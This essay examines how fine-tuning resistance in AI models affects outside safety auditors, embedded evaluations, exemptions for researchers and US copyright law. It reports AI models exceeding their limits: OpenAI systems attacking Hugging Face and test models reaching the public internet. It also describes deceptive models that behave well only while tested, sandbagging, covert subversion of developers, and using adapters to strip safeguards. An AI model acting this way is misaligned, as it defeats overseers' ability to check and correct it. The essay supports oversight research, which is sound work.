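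Evaluation researchers depended less on fine-tuning, and many needed only to sample answers. Some still wanted to fine-tune models to find abilities that appear only after further training. One expected prompting to stop being enough as models became more capable and people worried about a wider range of bad behaviour.

Eight of the 12 complained that developers said too little about the models they offered. Bucknall and Trager cite a published study whose author attributed a model's behaviour to its training on human feedback, then learned that the model had received none. An auditor who didn't know that a model was hardened could similarly mistake a failed fine-tuning run for evidence that the model lacked an ability.

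Bucknall and Trager recommend that developers offer a research API that supports at least supervised fine-tuning, and that they explain the fine-tuning algorithm. They also want researchers to have access to families of related models with different amounts and types of fine-tuning. If a family included the checkpoint from before a model was made resistant to fine-tuning, researchers would have a version without that resistance. OpenAI, however, has since been winding down self-serve fine-tuning for ordinary customers.

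### Access without safeguards

By 2026 some auditors had much more than black-box access, though their access often did not clearly include training. METR has said that OpenAI gave it access to GPT-5.6 Sol without safeguards for pre-release tests. A tester with such access can see how the model answers requests that safeguards would otherwise block. But removing safeguards does not by itself let the tester change the weights, so an ability that only fine-tuning would bring out could stay hidden.

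Apollo Research had less access to Anthropic's Claude Fable. It said in mid-2026 that it could not use Fable without the strict classifiers that screen requests about AI research. A METR researcher said that always having to use Fable with its safeguards on would seriously impair METR's measurements of how well models do AI research. These classifiers are separate from the model, so a developer can switch them off for one user without retraining it. If a restriction is trained into the weights, the developer can exempt an auditor only by supplying another version of the model.

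Apollo's tests of GPT-5.6 Sol show why an auditor might want white-box access as well as unfiltered answers. According to the news site Forkast, 16% of the model's samples included a statement that it might be in an alignment test, compared with 43% for a checkpoint of GPT-5.5. Apollo cautioned that the newer model might be less aware of being tested, or might be just as aware and mention it less often. Apollo Research (2026) argues for white-box access partly because a deceptive model that recognises a test could behave well until it ends.

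### Evaluators inside the companies

Pressure to give outside auditors deeper access grew after OpenAI's autonomous systems attacked Hugging Face. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model could not have caught the problem, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo also calls for training-run assessments, in which outsiders examine checkpoints, training transcripts, reward signals and the developer's response to warning signs. If the developer had added fine-tuning resistance late in training, those checkpoints would include a version without it, but the auditor would still need permission to fine-tune that version.

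In September 2026, frontier AI companies committed to giving outside evaluators employee-like access. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) welcomes the commitment but warns that it may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on the companies' decisions.

In October, Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR in *An update on independent evaluators*. Six METR employees received employee-like access, and Anthropic compared them to the examiners that regulators station inside banks. Anthropic can require narrow redactions in their reports but has no veto. Its other evaluators get less access and less freedom to publish. Taken literally, employee-like access would include fine-tuning, since Anthropic's own researchers train models in order to study them. How much training the METR team could do would also depend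 on how much computing power it received.

OpenAI followed on November 16 with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which covers agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and the interpretability company Goodfire. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the terms for Apollo, METR and Goodfire in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, and Transluce describes its own in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. The table shows what these terms offer and whether they could cover fine-tuning.

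| Assessor | Subject | Access | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Selected models and checkpoints, training data and records, monitoring systems, some staff, tools and computing | Not listed, but the tools and computing might allow it |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Answers from checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records | Not listed, but METR can run elicitation experiments |
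| Goodfire | Monitoring and debugging of training runs | Model internals, through Goodfire's own platform | Not listed |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | A handful of models, their raw reasoning, selected tests and past transcripts | Not listed, but Transluce can use some of its own tools and request more access |

An assessor can do a lot of this work without fine-tuning. Transluce, for example, can judge whether a test would catch deception by reading the test and the transcripts it produced. Apollo's assignment could be harder. Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) lists four claims that a developer should be able to make with confidence:

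1. Training did not reward subversion, meaning attempts by a model to undermine the alignment or control of itself or its successors.
2. Strong tests suggest that the model has no tendency towards it.
3. The model never attempted it while the company was using the model internally.
4. Monitors would detect any reasoning about it.

Apollo could investigate the first and third claims largely from records. A convincing test of the fourth might involve training a model organism to subvert its developer and checking whether OpenAI's monitors noticed. If OpenAI had hardened the model's character, Apollo would probably want a version from before the hardening.

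### The dispute over Apollo's access

The agreements also limit whom assessors can talk to and what they can publish. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes six people working inside OpenAI for four months under "scoped rules of access". NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that they must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee who contacts them and whom OpenAI has not approved in advance. Apollo can publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.

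Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the assessors could read OpenAI's internal messages, and that conversations with staff help auditors find their blind spots. OpenAI replied that the industry has no standards yet for embedded evaluations, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that the company expects to deepen the relationships over time. Transluce says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. Transluce also cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, though a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full report.

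Apollo had insisted on the right to explain publicly how its access was limited. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported on December 4 that Apollo considered the access too narrow for a credible embedded assessment. Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, said OpenAI had taken the whole assignment to cover "one part of one model's training".

Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* that Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, said Meinke had mischaracterised the initial access OpenAI had intended to give, and that discussions were continuing. Nightingale sided with Apollo in a memo calling the access insufficient to assess the claims in question. If Meinke's description is accurate, Apollo could report on whether that part of the training rewarded subversion, but it would have little basis for saying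 whether models had attempted subversion during internal use.

### What METR could conclude about Anthropic's models

An auditor with partial access can still reach a useful conclusion. In October 2026 METR published a *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic had judged that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of causing catastrophic harm through misalignment, which means having aims that their developer did not intend. METR thought this was probably right, mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause such harm, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training.

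METR was much less sure whether the models were misaligned. It called the report "far from adequate" for confidently ruling out misalignment, and it was not confident that the methods behind the assessment would detect a higher risk. It had also seen examples, missing from the public version, that suggested Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence implied.

Fine-tuning resistance could undermine this kind of reasoning. METR agreed mainly because the models had limited capabilities, but a hardened model's low score might reflect its resistance to fine-tuning instead of a real limit. In its guidance on third-party evaluations, OpenAI says that capability claims are "only as strong as the elicitation behind them". For a hardened model, readers would need to know which version the auditor tested, whether the auditor could fine-tune it, and how much the auditor spent trying.

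### Auditors who have only the public weights

Fine-tuning resistance need not hinder auditors inside a cooperating company, since the company can give them a version of the model without it, if one exists. The auditors may also be able to check from the training records that this version is otherwise the same model. Reviewers who use the model through an interface would have to trust the developer about that.

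Developers already give outside auditors versions of their models with reduced safeguards. OpenAI describes outside cybersecurity tests, some with reduced safeguards, in which its models reached the public internet and went beyond the intended limits of the test. Even a trustworthy auditor therefore needs a secure place to run a model with reduced safeguards.

If the developer supplied only the hardened version, auditors could run out of time. Some outside reviewers have had less than a week with a model before its release, and others more than 20 working days. At the slowdown Sakamoto and colleagues found for their larger locked model, a one-day training run would take 15 to 40 days.

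Academics who download a model's weights, by contrast, have white-box access without asking anyone, and the developer can't redact their findings or choose which employees they meet. Hossain and colleagues could attack 21 open-weight models because anyone can modify the public weights. But these researchers have only the version that the developer released. If it resists fine-tuning, they have to overcome that resistance themselves, usually without the developer's data or training settings. Fine-tuning resistance would therefore hinder them more than it hinders auditors who rely on the developer for access.

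A government institute would face the same problem with an open-weight model from a foreign company that refused to cooperate. It could probably afford more computing than a university, but it would have no unlocked version for comparison. Even well-funded testers may not run a full worst-case evaluation on other developers' models. OpenAI, for example, did not fine-tune the open-weight models it compared with gpt-oss. If those models had resisted fine-tuning, an equal comparison would have been more expensive.

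Hardened character could create a similar divide, although this is an inference from work on safeguards. Suppose an outside group suspects that a developer has trained a model to favour the developer's products. The group could question the model and read its activations, but the most direct test would be to compare it with a copy from before its character training. Only the developer could provide that copy, and a developer with something to hide would have good reason to refuse.

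## Whether researchers can be exempted

If fine-tuning resistance hinders safety research, developers could remove it for researchers and keep it for everyone else. They could give vetted researchers a copy of the model without the resistance, let them fine-tune such a copy on the developer's servers, or design the resistance so that a secret key turns it off. If developers do none of these, the law could at least allow researchers to remove the resistance themselves.

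Anyone designing an exemption has to decide who qualifies and consider how much damage one leak could do, whether other researchers can reproduce and publish the work, and whether the exemption still helps when a developer refuses to cooperate.

| Design | Who qualifies | What one leak would undo | Reproducing and publishing results | Without the developer's consent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unlocked copy | People the developer trusts with the weights | The lock, permanently and for everyone | Only other holders can repeat the work, and a contract may limit what they publish | Impossible |
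| Hosted fine-tuning | Potentially many more people, because nobody receives the weights | A stolen password exposes one account until the developer closes it | Other users can repeat the work while the service lasts | Impossible for an unlocked version |
| Secret key | People the developer trusts with the key | The lock on every copy already downloaded | Other key holders can repeat the work, but publishing a fine-tuned model might reveal the key | Impossible |
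| Legal permission | Anyone who meets the legal definition | Nothing, unless someone releases an unlocked model or a way to make one | Easiest, since anyone can download the same weights | Possible, if researchers can break the lock |

### An unlocked copy for vetted researchers

Researchers with an unlocked copy can run any experiment, including updating all the weights, adding noise, or computing gradients. The difficulty is keeping the copy secure, because anyone who obtains it can post it online.

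That risk grows with the number of holders. Suppose, for illustration, that each research group has a 1% chance of leaking its copy each year, independently of the others. With five groups, the chance of at least one leak in a year is 1 − 0.99⁵, or about 5%. With 50 groups, it is about 39%. A developer with a strong reason for the lock will therefore share the copy with very few people, probably at large institutions that can afford good security.

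The harm a leaked model could do depends on what its fine-tuning resistance was meant to prevent. A leaked model that could teach people to make pathogens might cause a catastrophe. A leaked copy from before character training might be no more dangerous than other open models, so a developer could share it more freely. This is an inference, because no developer is known to have run such a scheme for hardened character.

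The closest thing to a rule is the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary code that developers can sign to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. For the models that pose the greatest risks, signatories agree to give outside evaluators, as appropriate, the version with the fewest safety mitigations, such as a helpful-only model. If a fine-tuning lock counts as a safety mitigation, that would be the unlocked version.

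Developers can still dispute what is appropriate under the clause, and they may not regard a lock on character as a safety mitigation at all. A worst-case test also requires permission to fine-tune the model, which is separate from access to a particular version. The clause is written for evaluators of a developer's model, so it would not obviously help an academic who wanted to build a model organism from that model.

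OpenAI and Anthropic already make exceptions for cybersecurity. Through their trusted-access programmes, people who can show they do legitimate security work get models that refuse fewer requests. The case for these exceptions resembles the case for exempting safety researchers, since either a defender or an attacker may ask a model to find a flaw in a program.

These programmes relax the limits on what a model will answer, which a developer can do by changing the filters around a single set of weights. Removing fine-tuning resistance built into the weights would require a second set of weights.

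The programmes also exclude researchers outside cybersecurity, and people without an employer to vouch for them may struggle to qualify. In mid-2026 even Apollo Research could not use Fable without its classifiers. Embedded evaluators at two companies now have deeper access, but no programme appears to offer safety researchers in general an unlocked model to fine-tune.

### Fine-tuning on someone else's servers

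Researchers can fine-tune a model without holding its weights. Tinker, a service from Thinking Machines, shows how:

1. The user chooses a model, and the service attaches a new LoRA adapter to it.
2. The user's own program sends a batch of training examples. The service runs the model forwards and backwards and computes the gradient for the adapter.
3. The program tells the service to update the adapter, then sends the next batch.
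4. The user draws answers from the adapted model and saves the adapter.

This gives users more control than a service that takes a file of examples and returns a finished model. The user's program controls each step, so it can grade the model's answers and run its own form of reinforcement learning. In the notation used earlier, the user trains the adapter BA without needing a copy of W.

Tinker offers open-weight models, so at present it mainly saves users from having to buy hardware. If it hosted an open-weight model hardened against fine-tuning, its users would have better computers but would still have to overcome the model's resistance. Only the developer could offer a version without that resistance through the same kind of interface. The developer could then give access to far more people than it would trust with a copy of the model, monitor for abuse, and close stolen accounts.

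Hosting still leaves some risk of a leak. TAR changes a model's weights but not its architecture, so an adapter trained on the unlocked version could also be loaded onto the public one. An attacker might use the service to train an adapter that removes the unlocked model's refusals, then download it and apply it to the public model. Nobody appears to have tested whether this would work. A developer could prevent it by keeping adapters on its servers, but outside researchers would then need the service to examine each other's results.

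Some of the most useful tests would fit this interface well. A LoRA service could easily handle the single-answer training that exposed a sandbagging model in the auditing game. Other experiments need more:

- Full-weight fine-tuning, which produced more durable model organisms than LoRA did.
- Noise injection, which changes the base weights.
- Probes, steering and ablation, which read or change activations.
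- Activation oracles, which take another model's activations as input.

A developer could add some of these functions to the interface, or go as far as the de facto white-box access that Casper, Ezell and colleagues propose. Each addition would take engineering work and might reveal more about the weights.

The developer would also see every experiment and could block it. Automatic screening would especially hinder worst-case evaluations, because their training data looks like an attacker's. Someone at the company would have to approve the project and switch the screening off. Anyone reproducing the work would also depend on the company. OpenAI's decision to wind down self-serve fine-tuning shows how a provider can end a line of research for ordinary business reasons.

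### A secret key

A keyed lock would let the developer release one set of weights to everyone. People without the key could run the model but not fine-tune it effectively, while researchers with the key could train it normally. The researchers' results would apply directly to the released model because they would be studying the same weights.

*Towards Building Non-Fine-Tunable Foundation Models* comes closest to describing such a lock. The developer trains the model so that most of what it learns sits in a small part of the network. A mask, which is a list marking each weight as inside or outside that part, stays secret. If M is the mask, with 1 for the chosen weights and 0 for the rest, someone who has it can fine-tune with the update

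θ − η(M ⊙ ∇L(θ))

where ⊙ means multiplying the two lists entry by entry. This changes only the chosen weights. Someone without the mask changes the others too, which is supposed to disrupt what the model has learned and limit the gains from training.

The method's developers report that it weakened unauthorised fine-tuning on a range of tasks. No outside team appears to have tested how well it resists attack or how well authorised fine-tuning works. An attacker who knew the method would try to work out the mask from the weights, for example by looking for the weights that training had changed most. Other defences have done much worse in outside tests than in their developers' own, so the reported results are weak evidence that a key could keep determined attackers out.

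Simpler keys would not work. Rescaling a model's layers by secret factors leaves an imbalance that anyone can see and correct. The password in a password-locked model unlocks a hidden ability but doesn't affect whether people can fine-tune the model.

Even a sound key would be hard to keep secret. A mask for a model with 8 billion weights takes up only 1 gigabyte at one bit per weight, compared with 16 gigabytes for the weights at two bytes each. If the mask leaked, the developer couldn't change the lock on copies that people had already downloaded. And if every researcher had the same mask, the developer couldn't tell who had leaked it.

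Publishing a fine-tuned model could also reveal the key. If fine-tuning changed only the weights in the mask, anyone could subtract the public model from the fine-tuned version and see which weights had moved. Researchers could therefore describe their model organisms but not release them, and other groups would have to take the results on trust or get the key themselves.

### The petition for an AI research exemption

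Only legal permission could help researchers whose work a developer opposes. In the United States, the law most likely to obstruct them is section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA). Since 1998 it has prohibited bypassing technical measures that control access to copyrighted works, even for a lawful purpose. *The Copyright Office Renewed Every Repair Exemption but One* (Gayed, 2026) gives the example of a hospital that may break the law by bypassing a software lock to repair an MRI scanner it owns.

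The Librarian of Congress can grant exemptions for three years at a time, on the advice of the Register of Copyrights, who heads the Copyright Office. As the U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024) explains, petitioners have to show that the prohibition is hindering lawful uses of a work, or probably will within three years; it is not enough that what they want to do is important.

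In 2023 Jonathan Weiss petitioned for permission to bypass access controls on generative AI models to study their biases. Supporters included the Hacking Policy Council, the security company HackerOne, and academics from MIT, Princeton and Stanford. They asked the Office to widen the exemption to "trustworthiness" research, which would also cover discrimination, copyright infringement and harmful outputs. They argued that account rules, request limits and models' safeguards hindered researchers, and that fear of lawsuits deterred people from trying.

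Groups representing film studios, record companies, news publishers and video game makers opposed the petition, as did the bodies that license copy protection for DVDs and Blu-ray discs. They said the proposed exemption was so broad that it might cover disc players containing AI. They also said the real obstacle was companies' terms of use, which an exemption from section 1201 could not change.

The petition had considerable support inside the government. Senator Mark Warner and the Justice Department's computer crime section wrote in favour of protecting AI research beyond security. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration, or NTIA (2024), which the Register must consult, proposed exempting good-faith tests for bias, discrimination, infringement or harmful outputs. Researchers would have to work in a setting designed to avoid harm and use the results mainly to make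 the system more trustworthy.

A worst-case evaluation would probably fit that wording, since it looks for harmful outputs. A model organism fits less well, because the researcher makes a copy of the system less trustworthy to learn something general.

NTIA nevertheless agreed with the opponents about most of the barriers. It thought that opening a new account after a ban, or getting around a limit on requests, did not count as bypassing an access control, but that some jailbreaks did. A company may train its model not to reveal the system prompt, the hidden instructions that guide the model's behaviour, and these instructions may be under copyright. In NTIA's view, a researcher who tricked the model into revealing them would be bypassing an access control.

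### Why the Copyright Office refused

Register of Copyrights Shira Perlmutter recommended refusing the exemption on October 18, 2024. According to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Final Rule Published in Ninth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding* (2024), the Librarian adopted all of her recommendations. The refusal rested on the finding that section 1201 was not what held researchers back, although Perlmutter considered the research valuable and probably lawful under copyright.

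The evidence came mostly from online services such as ChatGPT and Midjourney, whose owners can close a researcher's account regardless of copyright law. Researchers in one study left Baidu's chatbot Ernie out of their main experiment because repeated jailbreaks led to suspension. They did not say that section 1201 had deterred them from getting around the suspension. Midjourney banned another researcher who was investigating whether it copied protected images. The researcher opened two more accounts and finished the project, and there was no sign that Midjourney had threatened a claim under section 1201.

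The U.S. Copyright Office also doubted that the research broke the prohibition at all. The law applies to a measure that normally requires "the application of information, or a process or a treatment", with the copyright owner's authority, to gain access. A password system fits that description, but someone who opens a new account and uses its password has not bypassed it, unlike someone who hacks into an account. Limits on requests only require the user to wait, and a model's safeguards let through an almost endless variety of prompts without any special information.

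The academics had also briefly raised fine-tuning, citing a study in which further training weakened a model's safety training, sometimes unintentionally. Perlmutter wrote that a legal claim based on fine-tuning "would encounter several challenges" and that safety training was unlikely to count as an effective access control, partly because even harmless fine-tuning could weaken it.

NTIA and Perlmutter disagreed about whether fear of the law was a harm. NTIA gave weight to academics' statements that legal uncertainty discouraged them, and to an open letter on independent evaluation with more than 350 signatures. Perlmutter wanted specific examples of projects abandoned because of section 1201, and found none. She added that an unnecessary exemption could do harm by implying that similar research without an exemption was illegal.

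The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office* points out that researchers could use the Office's reasoning in their defence if a company threatened them under section 1201. But a finding that the law probably doesn't apply gives less protection than an exemption, and techniques the Office did not consider may still carry legal risk.

Perlmutter's reasons hardly cover hardened models that people can download. The U.S. Copyright Office confined its analysis to online services because the supporters had given no example of the law hindering research on open models. It noted that evaluators favoured Meta's open models because they could test them locally without losing an account. If developers began releasing open models with strong locks, researchers could bring evidence that didn't exist in 2024.

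### Would a lock inside downloaded weights be an access control?

Whether researchers can be exempted is unsettled, partly because section 1201 protects only access to copyrighted works, and it is undecided whether copyright covers a model's weights. A computer trains the weights automatically, so they may lack the human authorship that copyright requires. If copyright does not cover them, section 1201 might not apply to a lock on them, although other programs supplied with the model could still have protection.

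If copyright does cover them, the answer may depend on how the lock works. The table applies the legal definition to the main kinds of lock, and its entries are inferences rather than rulings.

| Lock | Does the user need something from the owner to gain access? | Is it likely to be an access control? |
|---|---|---|
| TAR | No. Anyone with the weights can run and read the model | Probably not |
| Data filtering | No. The missing knowledge was never in the model | Almost certainly not |
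| DLR-LOCK | No. Training takes longer but needs no permission | Probably not |
| Secret key | Yes for effective fine-tuning, but not for running or reading the model | Unclear |
| Split deployment | Yes, if the developer's server asks for a password | Probably, for the layers on the server |

The best argument against treating TAR or DLR-LOCK as an access control is that the user already has access. Someone who has downloaded the model can copy every weight and run any prompt. The lock restricts only what they can turn the model into. A developer could reply that the law also covers removing or impairing a protective measure, and that fine-tuning can remove the lock, but this matters only if the lock controlled access in the first place.

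A key gives the developer a better case, since it is information that the user applies with the owner's permission. The developer might argue that the key gives access to a trainable version of the work. A researcher might answer that there is only one version, which anyone can already read, and that the key affects how well a training program works on it.

One of Perlmutter's reasons in the 2024 decision would become weaker as locks improved. Safety training looked unlike an access control partly because harmless fine-tuning could undo it by accident, which would not be true of a lock that survived thousands of fine-tuning steps. Researchers would therefore find it harder to rely on that reason the more a lock hindered them.

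A model's licence could matter as much as the technical barrier to fine-tuning. Under section 1201, bypassing a technological measure counts as circumvention only if it is done "without the authority of the copyright owner". If the licence lets anyone modify the weights, a researcher could argue that it also permits removing the barrier. A licence that prohibited tampering would rule out that argument and might also let the developer sue for breach of contract.

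Researchers might also use the existing exemption for good-faith security research. NTIA had suggested reading it to cover some trustworthiness research. Perlmutter declined, partly because the exemption requires a lawfully acquired device or the system owner's permission, which people testing an online service without approval don't have. Someone running downloaded weights on their own computer could meet that condition more easily. The research would also have to count as security research, which a test of whether criminals could remove a model's safeguards seems to do, but a study of how training produces flattery probably doesn't.

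Even a full exemption might not let researchers share their tools, because Section 1201 separately restricts supplying tools for bypassing access controls. NTIA warns that exemptions can be worthless to people who need someone else's help to use them. If a keyed lock counted as an access control, a university group might be allowed to break it but have no lawful way to get the software from the group that had worked out how. Each group might then have to work out how to break the same lock on its own.

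Giving researchers permission to break a lock would not make it easier to break. The main obstacle with DLR-LOCK is the computation that training takes, which no exemption can reduce. Permission would help most with a lock that researchers could break easily but were afraid to, and attackers could break such a lock just as easily.

### The next rulemaking

The government is already considering exemptions for the next period. According to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* (2026), petitions were due on August 24, 2026, and the Office has grouped the new and contested requests into ten classes. Supporters have until December 7 to submit their first comments, opponents have until February 22, 2027, and final replies are due on March 22. Exemptions renewed in this round will last from October 2027 to October 2030.

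The classes that Gayed mentions include captioning, disc playback, smart televisions, video games and repair. None of these concerns AI safety research, although Gayed does not name all ten classes. If no petition covers AI safety research, researchers would normally have to wait for the following round, and a new exemption might not take effect until 2030.

Some existing exemptions may still help. Gayed reports that the Office intends to renew the exemption for security research and two that let researchers at non-profit institutions bypass locks on texts and films to analyse them in bulk. The Office confirmed that such analysis can include compiling data to train AI models. Academics who wanted to teach a filtered model the biology removed from its training data might therefore be able to collect some of the material by bypassing the locks on electronic books, without bypassing any on the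 model.

### Promises not to sue

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre et al., 2024) proposes two voluntary commitments that AI developers could make to protect researchers. A legal safe harbour would commit a company not to sue people who do good-faith safety research and disclose their findings responsibly. A technical safe harbour would commit it not to suspend their accounts. Independent bodies such as universities could help decide who qualifies, to stop companies from favouring friendly researchers.

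The proposal covers both lawsuits and account closures because protection against only one would be inadequate. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that a promise not to sue does not prevent a company from closing an account. The U.S. Copyright Office quoted this point when it refused the exemption, as evidence that legal protection would not solve the researchers' problem.

Developers have given researchers some protection. Several large companies had already promised not to sue people who look for conventional security flaws, and OpenAI extended its promise to academic research on model safety after seeing an early draft of the proposal. Signatories to the EU Code of Practice also agree not to retaliate against outside evaluators who meet certain conditions for testing their models or publishing the results. Meta, which released some of the most widely used open-weight models, declined to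 sign the Code.

For a hardened open-weight model, the legal promise could be a sentence in the licence allowing good-faith researchers to remove the lock and share their methods with one another. Because section 1201 applies only to people who act without the copyright owner's authority, that sentence would largely settle the copyright question for the model, however courts treat such locks in general. The developer would lose little protection by including it, since criminals ignore licences.

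The technical promise is harder to keep for a hardened model than for an online service, where the company only has to leave the researcher's account open. The developer of a hardened model would have to supply or host an unlocked version, which brings back the problems of leaks and vetting. A developer that wanted to avoid scrutiny could refuse both promises, and researchers would then have to unlock the model themselves, at their own expense and legal risk.
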